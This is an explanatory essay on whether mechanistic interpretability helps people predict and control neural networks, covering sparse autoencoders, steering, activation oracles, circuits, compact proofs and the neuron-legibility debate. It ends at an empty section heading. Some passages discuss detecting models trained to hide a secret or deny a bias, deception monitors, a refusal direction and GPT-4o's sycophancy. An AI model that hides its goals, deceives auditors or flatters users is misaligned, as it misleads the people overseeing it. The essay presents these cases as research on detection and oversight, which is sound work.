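# Do mechanistic explanations of neural networks help people predict and control them?

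## What counts as a mechanistic explanation, a prediction and a means of control

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Its designers choose a structure and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on the examples. A large language model is a neural network that produces text in word fragments called tokens. Nobody writes the rules by which it answers one question and refuses another. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules by looking for the parts of a trained network that produce a behaviour, and for what each part does.

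*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as more precise control. Researchers disagree about how well current explanations meet that standard and whether they need to. Some expect large benefits only from a full account of a network's internals. Others think that careful study of inputs and outputs gives developers, auditors and users most of what they want. A middle group uses internal signals without waiting for a mechanistic explanation. These researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "explain", "predict" and "control" to mean different things.

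### Inside a network

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. The numbers between the input and output words are called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, rerun the model and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist being able to measure and move each atom at will. Even complete knowledge of these low-level facts does not by itself provide an understanding of the whole system.

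The first difficulty is choosing the parts, because a single neuron, the smallest unit of a network, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns or directions in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, as long as only a few are active at any time. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means the internal direction and sometimes what the direction represents, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. A researcher can locate a vehicle correctly but be wrong about its content.

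By early 2025 the most popular tool for finding features without deciding beforehand what to look for was the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and its close relatives. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for entry $i$, and $f_i$, which is zero for most entries, is how strongly that entry is active. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which an entry is most active and labels it. Rewriting activations in this way loses information. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced real activations with the output of a dictionary of 16 million entries. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. An SAE also describes only what the activations contain,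 not how the network computed them or what it does with them next.

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation. Ablation removes the activation, for instance by setting it to zero, while patching replaces it with the activation from another input. Suppose a researcher runs the prompt "the capital of France is" and overwrites one component's activation with the one it had on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test can't show whether the component also carries information common to both prompts, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

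A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think carries out a particular computation. They usually pick a task and a set of prompts, use patching to find the components and connections the task depends on, and then propose a role for each. They judge the circuit by its faithfulness (how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour), minimality (whether it contains anything unnecessary) and completeness (whether it leaves out anything important).

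Other tools start from a concept and look for a representation of it in the network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone already thought to look for. Because it detects only correlation, it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A steering vector $v$ is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has at least some causal influence on it.

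### Tools that put activations into words

Most of these methods produce numbers or diagrams that only a specialist can use. An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from a copy of the model under study. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation $v$ from the other model, scaled to the size of the oracle's own activation $h$ at that spot:

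$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions that another model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The tests used different tasks. In one, the model under study had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of data) to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that did not contain the word and had to name the word.

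Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) observe in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that an oracle's reply does not indicate how reliable it is. They compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. Having the oracle score every possible answer gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but this requires the auditor to list the possible answers beforehand. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that the concept is absent.

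Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits their training to things researchers can already check. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) does without such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, and training reduces the average squared error between the rebuilt version and the original:

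$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction, their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective rewards a description for being true, or even for being readable. The researchers keep the text readable by first training both models on summaries and by penalising drift. False details still get in. On a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the passage never mentions, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

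### Mechanisms and causes

Whether an NLA's paragraph about an activation counts as a mechanistic explanation depends on what a mechanism is. Philosophers of science have studied that question mostly with examples from biology and neuroscience. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Later philosophers loosened this definition. The minimal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) drops the regularity requirement, so something that works only once can still be a mechanism. It still requires parts that act and interact, and whose organisation makes them responsible for the phenomenon.

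The hardest part of a mechanistic explanation is describing how the components are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. Each grain adds to the pile's mass wherever it lies, but the clock's parts are not interchangeable and work only in the right arrangement. A list of forty components that are active whenever a model refuses a request does not describe this kind of organisation. To turn the list into a mechanistic explanation, a researcher would have to add what each component does and how the components affect one another.

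An accurate prediction is not necessarily an explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. The gas law gives the rate at which a heated balloon expands, but the balloon expands because the molecules inside move faster. Philosophers call a description a purely phenomenal model if it covers a system's inputs, its outputs and the conditions that modify them, but omits the internal causal structure. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, find the same gap in common methods of explainable AI, which show which parts of an input weighed most in a decision or what change to it would have reversed the outcome. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label shows that it affected the classification, but not why the model relied on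 it more than on the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict.

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation builds on the idea that if C really causes E, then changing C in the right way is a means of changing E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* treats this idea as common sense. On Woodward's account, explaining an outcome means saying how it would have been different if something else had been different. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, also cites Woodward's preference for causal relationships that are stable, meaning that they continue to hold across a large range of background circumstances.

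A causal explanation doesn't require looking inside the system. Smoking explained lung cancer before anyone could describe the steps in between. Similarly, a relational description of a neural network states how behaviour depends on inputs, context or training, and leaves out the internal parts. It can still be causal, provided that someone has varied the input and not just observed the network. Conversely, a researcher can examine a network's internal parts with a probe and find only a correlation. An account is mechanistic if it covers the internal parts and their organisation, and causal if the relationship it describes holds when someone intervenes.

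Mechanist and interventionist accounts fit together fairly well. In 2002 Woodward himself defined a model of a mechanism in interventionist terms. In such a model, the behaviour of each part follows a generalisation that holds under interventions, one can change each generalisation without changing the others, and together they show how the output would vary if any part changed. Siegel and Craver (2023) warn against pitting the two theories against each other, and show how a mechanist can count some input-output laws as explanatory and others not. Whether a law counts as explanatory depends on the question asked. For example, "because somebody heated it" is a good answer to why a particular balloon expanded, but doesn't explain how heating makes balloons expand.

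### One behaviour at four levels

The same holds for a language model. Suppose a shop uses one to recommend one of four laptops from a list, and the staff notice that it tends to pick the laptop at the top. This example is invented, including the model, its components and all the figures.

The staff can begin with input-output dependence. They shuffle every list at random and count how often the model recommends the laptop in each position. It recommends the first laptop 55% of the time and each of the other three 15% of the time. Because the staff randomized the order, they know that position causes the difference. They couldn't have learned this from old logs in which the shop always listed its best laptop first, because the model might simply have been choosing well. The staff can now predict the average pattern of choices on similar lists. They can also correct for the bias by asking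 four times, with each laptop first once, and averaging the results. A laptop that is no better or worse than the others then gets (55 + 15 + 15 + 15) / 4 = 25%, its fair share. The staff still don't know whether the bias extends to lists of forty items, or how to train it out of the model.

An internal readout is a property that someone can read off the activations. Engineers take a thousand old answers, note which choices changed when they reshuffled the list, and train a probe to recognise those cases from the activations just before the model names a laptop. The probe is right nine times in ten. The staff can now flag a particular answer as driven by position without running the prompt again, whereas the counts gave them only an average. They cannot yet use the probe to change anything. It may respond to something that merely accompanies the bias, such as the four laptops being nearly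 equal in quality, which is when the order of the list would matter most.

An internal handle is something in the activations that changes the behaviour when engineers change it. The engineers compute a steering vector, the average difference between the activations behind position-driven answers and those behind the rest, and subtract it while the model runs. The share of first-place picks falls from 55% to 30%. The engineers now know a cause inside the model and can predict roughly what a somewhat weaker or stronger subtraction will do. They still don't know how this direction in the activations produces the effect, or what else depends on it. If the model also uses it to keep the steps of a recipe in order, the subtraction will disrupt its recipes too. Sharkey and colleagues describe a real example, a "refusal direction" in chat models, on which the refusal of harmful requests causally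 depends.

A circuit explains the steps that produce the bias. In the invented model, certain attention heads (components that move information from one place in a text to another) mark whichever item follows a colon. Heads in a later layer copy the marked item to the spot where the answer begins, and the final layers raise the probability of that item. This explanation leads to testable predictions. Ablating the marking heads should remove the bias. Patching in their activations from a prompt where the colon comes just before the third laptop should make the model favour the third laptop. A list with no colon should produce no bias, which staff who only shuffled their standard lists would have had little reason to test. The engineers could also use the circuit to make a narrower repair, cutting the connection between the marking heads and the copying heads but leaving the mark in place for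 the recipes.

These advantages depend on the circuit being correct, and matching outputs are weak evidence of that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. A circuit traced only on laptop lists may also be less useful for predicting how the model chooses between job applicants than a simple regularity checked on fifty kinds of list. (Whether one explanation can be both general and precise is disputed.) The four levels are therefore useful for different things, and a lower-level description of the network does not simply replace a higher-level one.

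A tool can also belong to more than one level. The strength of an SAE feature is a readout, but the feature becomes a handle when someone steers with it, or a node when someone builds it into a circuit. Oracles and NLAs give readouts as sentences, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one of these readouts as a handle. While Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description at the line break suggested a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, the couplet no longer ended on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

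### Four tasks and their baselines

Half is a good result for showing that the description had some causal connection to the output, which was the researchers' aim, but a poor one for an engineer who needs a reliable control. People who claim that interpretability "works" often don't say which task they mean, and there are at least four worth distinguishing.

| Task | In the laptop case | A baseline to beat |
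|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Will the model favour the top item in a list of nine holiday flats? | A forecast from the model's earlier answers alone |
| Predicting the effect of an internal intervention | How far will first-place picks fall after ablation of the marking heads? | The fall after ablation of the same number of heads chosen at random |
| Detecting a hidden property | Did someone train the model to favour one brand and to deny it? | Questioning the model and reading what it writes |
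| Changing behaviour without side effects | Can engineers remove the bias and keep everything else? | An instruction to ignore the order, a shuffled list, or fine-tuning |

A baseline is the simplest rival method that a tool must beat to be worth using. Without one, a raw score can make a tool look more useful than it is. Someone who always guesses "the top laptop" is right 55% of the time on the shop's lists, so a tool that predicts the choice with 60% accuracy improves on that guess by only five percentage points. The fair measure is uplift, the difference between how well people do a task with the tool and without it.

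The right baseline depends on the task. A predicted effect of ablation means little until someone has also ablated random parts of the network, because damage to almost any part changes something. A method for finding a hidden property should be compared with determined questioning of the model without access to its internals. When Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with secrets, the strongest black-box method, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, was to put words such as "The secret is" into the conversation and let the model continue. An oracle that beat other white-box methods, those that read or change activations or weights, but lost to this one would have been of little use to an auditor. A test of control needs two comparisons, one on the unwanted behaviour and one on everything the repair was supposed to leave unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues wrote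 in early 2025 that fair comparisons on tasks not chosen to suit the tool were still relatively uncommon, and that the attempts so far had not shown interpretability tools to be consistently useful.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others, because they require different knowledge. Detection can rely on correlation alone. Sharkey and colleagues describe a monitor that cannot distinguish a model that recognises deception in a text from a model that is itself deceiving. It would raise false alarms but could still help catch deception. The same signal would be a bad target for steering, because suppressing it might stop the model from recognising other people's lies but not from lying itself.

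People can control a model without being able to predict its behaviour, and the reverse is also true. The laptop engineers can reduce first-place picks to 30% without knowing whether the bias will appear in a list of holiday flats. The staff with their shuffled lists knew which laptop the model would favour but had no way to change its internals. Someone may also predict the effect of an intervention correctly but predict ordinary behaviour poorly. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit may match a network's average performance over a set of prompts but approximate its behaviour badly on any individual prompt. An engineer could then predict quite well what ablation does to the average and still be unable to tell a customer which laptop the model will recommend.

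## The case for full mechanistic understanding

Some researchers expect a full account of a network's internals to help people predict its behaviour, detect problems and control it, because all three tasks would draw on the same knowledge of the parts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for seeking this knowledge in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Amodei argued that as long as developers can't understand the structure that training produces, they can neither confidently predict harmful behaviour nor rule it out. He hoped for a "brain scan" that would show whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

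In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao gave two reasons for wanting more than detection. The first reason is that people sometimes can't tell from outward behaviour which of two hypotheses is true, such as whether a model is well behaved or only pretending to be. Gao compares testing from outside to looking for a bug by printing out a few of a program's values. With a debugger, a programmer can inspect the program as it runs, and soon finds mistaken assumptions that the printed values gave no reason to question. The second reason is that future AI systems will differ from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have some chance of telling when it will stop working.

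Christopher Potts of Stanford University makes an engineering case for mechanistic understanding in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He compares AI developers who see no need for theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. "Deep causal theories always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products", he writes. He cites the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text), which led to better designs for a rival type of language model. In another of his examples, researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found the limits of the original scheme and replaced it with ones that can handle much longer texts.

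These examples support a weaker claim than Gao's. Potts counts improvised analysis as interpretability, and none of the improvements required anyone to understand a whole network. He also concedes that he has no success story in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, they didn't use circuit analysis. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

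A theory that is useful for engineering might not be about circuits. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse statistics of training, such as how a network's performance depends on its size. They point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Its writers do not want a theory that describes everything, because it would be like a map as big as the world.

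### What has to be true

The ambitious view assumes that a network's behaviour comes from parts it reuses, that those parts keep their roles on new inputs, that knowing them shows where to intervene, and that people or AI systems can find and understand the whole explanation. Any one of these premises could be false even if the other three are true.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated the programme that follows from the first of these. Once researchers understand a network's components and how they interact, they should be able to reason about the entire network. The objection is that suitable components may not exist. *Towards Monosemanticity* rejected neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. An author's comment on *the strong feature hypothesis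 could be wrong* distinguishes two ways this approach could fail. A network might use features that are very hard for people to understand, or features might be the wrong way to describe it.

One reason to expect a model's parts to keep their roles is that its weights don't change after training, so a neuron applies the same formula to whatever reaches it. But the formula can have a different effect when its inputs fall outside the range researchers studied, or when later layers use the result differently. The labels researchers give neurons are even less stable. Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), found that a neuron could seem to represent one clear concept on one collection of texts and a different concept on another. Someone who had seen only the first collection would have wrongly predicted the neuron's behaviour on the second.

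Knowing how a network's parts connect can guide an intervention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary findings, reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change what the model does. An engineer could then choose a feature to steer with by tracing its connections rather than by trial and error. Critics reply that engineers often find a usable steering vector without a mechanistic explanation, and that finding the cause of a problem does not guarantee a fix without side effects. If a hundred components each contribute a little to a behaviour and also do other work, the behaviour will be hard to remove even if a complete diagram shows why.

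The most doubtful premise is that people can find a complete explanation of a network and hold it in mind. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. A model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026), its public catalogue of model internals listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models but only 1.3 million community explanations. Potts describes sceptics who think that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. He replies that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system that people built,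 and that biologists are not deterred from studying harder ones. Simon and colleagues agree that nothing in a network is hidden, but see its complexity as the real obstacle.

AI systems could do most of the reading. Developers would then depend on an explanation that no person had fully checked, and they would need a way to tell a good explanation from one that was only plausible. For very small networks, researchers have both a nearly complete explanation and a strict way to check it.

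### A network that adds modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours: 50 + 75 is 125, which is 12 past a full turn, so the answer is 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition. They gave it 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The trained network turns each number into angles and adds by rotating, rather than carrying digits as a pupil would.

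Write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network's first step converts the input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. It uses only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention heads and neurons then multiply these values together and combine the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

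$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

The network now has the angle of the sum, but it still has to turn the angle back into a number. For every candidate answer $c$ it computes a score, called a logit, and the candidate with the highest logit is its answer. The output weights contain $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$, and a third identity gives

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

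Adding up the five frequencies, each with a positive weight $\alpha_k$, gives the logit:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that 113 divides $k(a+b-c)$. Because 113 is prime and does not divide $k$, it must divide $a+b-c$, so $c$ is the correct answer. One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the highest-scoring wrong candidate would score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$, so a very small error could lift it above the correct answer. The other frequencies widen the gap, since a wrong candidate that scores well on one of them usually scores badly on another. If all five weights were 1, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong one, 16 steps away, would score about 2.6.

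This formula predicts that, for all 12,769 inputs, the logits depend on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum modulo 113, so each of the 113 candidates should score nearly the same for 5 + 7 as for 50 + 75. Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounts for about 95% of the variation in the logits. It also predicts the effect of interventions. Ablating any one of the five frequencies made the network perform worse, while ablating any other frequency did no harm.

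Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to study a change during training. The network got its training examples right early on but failed on the held-out pairs for thousands of further steps before improving rapidly, a pattern called grokking. Measurements restricted to the five frequencies showed the rotation mechanism growing long before test scores showed any sign of improvement. The researchers could only make these measurements in retrospect, however, because they identified the five frequencies from the finished network.

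For ordinary prediction the formula wasn't needed. Anyone can run all 12,769 sums in moments and record the answers. What it adds is a reason why the answers are right, and knowledge of what would break them. It also took a great deal of work on a task with an exact mathematical structure, which recommending laptops or refusing a request may not have. (Whether other networks that learn this task use the same mechanism is a separate dispute.)

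### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure how useful an explanation like this one is. They asked how long a proof has to be to guarantee that a network reaches a certain accuracy, measuring length by the computation needed to check the proof against the network's weights. Their networks had one attention layer and were trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

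Suppose the network receives four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. Someone who knows nothing about its internals can run all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the right answers. This proves the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer. The same person can also give a very short proof that accuracy is at least zero.

Understanding the network makes an intermediate approach possible. The network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A proof that uses this mechanism can handle huge groups of lists together. It checks how much attention might go to smaller numbers instead of the largest, and whether that could make a wrong answer score highest. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64³ = 262,144) and doesn't depend on the length of the list. If the explanation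 is wrong, however convincing it sounds, the weights don't satisfy the inequalities that the proof needs, and the guaranteed accuracy drops.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need and provide more mechanistic understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle they found to extending the method is that every explanation leaves out some apparently structureless noise in the weights. In practice the small errors this causes mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the output away from the right answer, and the losses compound from one step of the network to the next.

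Later work extended the method to other small networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Other researchers' earlier explanations gave no useful bound, a defect nobody could have found by reading them. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained what a layer of neurons computes by treating each neuron as one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without checking each input.

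All of these networks have one layer, and their task, naming the largest number, can be specified in one sentence. Nobody has written a comparable specification for honesty. Since Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, have argued that proof is too strict a standard. They want heuristic estimates that assume unexplained errors are unrelated until someone finds evidence otherwise. Such an estimate would not have to assume the worst case, but it could be wrong.

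### Training a network to be readable

Another way to deal with the complexity is to build networks that are simpler inside. In OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers have fewer paths to trace.

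The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, and replaced every removed activation with its average. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string.

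This comes close to a standard Gao set earlier. Gao asked for "necessary and sufficient explanations" of when a feature is active, in reply to a post in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) about how much SAEs lose when they reconstruct activations. In the sparse models, the few remaining parts are sufficient for the task. They are also necessary, because deleting them from the full network destroys its ability to do the task.

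Researchers used one of the circuits to predict how the model would handle unusual inputs. The model detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. That average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes about nesting when lists were long, and it did. A tester who knew only that the model usually closed brackets correctly would have had no particular reason to try long lists. Gao hopes for this kind of benefit on a larger scale.

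Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so no company would build its main product this way. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one and linking the two, so that people can study the first to learn about the second. But an explanation of the sparse model might not be true of the existing one, which is the same problem that SAEs have.

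### Are ordinary neurons already legible?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped to establish the case against using neurons as the units of study, but withdrew much of it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that networks don't pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can study their neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers don't need an SAE or an expensive sparse model to find suitable parts, because the neurons already are suitable.

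The best-known evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. He and a colleague had also interpreted one circuit as storing a car feature in a combination of dog neurons, but there is a simpler explanation, since no later part of the network uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable, but when Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements and the same size and data, 99–100% of them were.

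Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. In his account, much of what looks like a mixture is one idea that branched out during training. For example, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and whether one includes weak activations, and he warns against relying on any one score.

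Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations at every step raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another model could tell a passage on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It also guessed the neuron's activation on each token, and substituting these guesses for the neuron's ablated strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Random text is an easy comparison, because the description of a Colorado neuron need only separate passages about Colorado from unrelated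 text such as recipes and football reports. The repair test is better evidence, since it shows that the description captures something the rest of the model uses.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Their work comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the word "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it is the name of a Gospel's author. Anyone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see two unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.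 Facts were more dispersed. It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons had to do with the fact. A neuron can thus be easy to read and still be a poor place to make a repair. (Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses in *Part 2*, with mixed results against trained tools.)

A theoretical argument also supports Cammarata's side. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress many features into the running total passed from layer to layer, where space is scarce. She doesn't expect this compression, called superposition, among the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference.

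*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most specific reply to Goodfire, accepts that a model relies on few of its neurons and measures how many in 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families show the same pattern, less steeply. Goodfire's own figure also grows when it includes an always-active expert that Tigges and colleagues had left alone. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

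These measurements are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But they make it less likely that one person could follow everything a large model does, even for one token. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

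Other researchers doubt that the finding changes much. Although Potts believes in deep theories, he called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Nanda's team had already turned from full reverse-engineering to nearer-term problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

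testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but returns to the original purpose of the field, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A description of a neuron comes from texts that somebody has already run through the model. The 95% and 73% figures show that such descriptions predict the neuron's activity. Neither figure measures whether someone who had read all of them could say what the model would do in a situation unlike any of those texts.

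## The case for describing behaviour from the outside

Someone who wants to know what a model does in an unfamiliar situation can put it in that situation and record the result. Some researchers think that developers, auditors and users gain more from doing this systematically than from studying neurons. It produces a relational description, which states how the model's behaviour depends on its situation. Much of the argument for this approach is criticism of mechanistic interpretability. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that large models are too complex for small explanations, and that years of investment in finding such explanations have produced almost nothing.

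### Can a large model have a small explanation?

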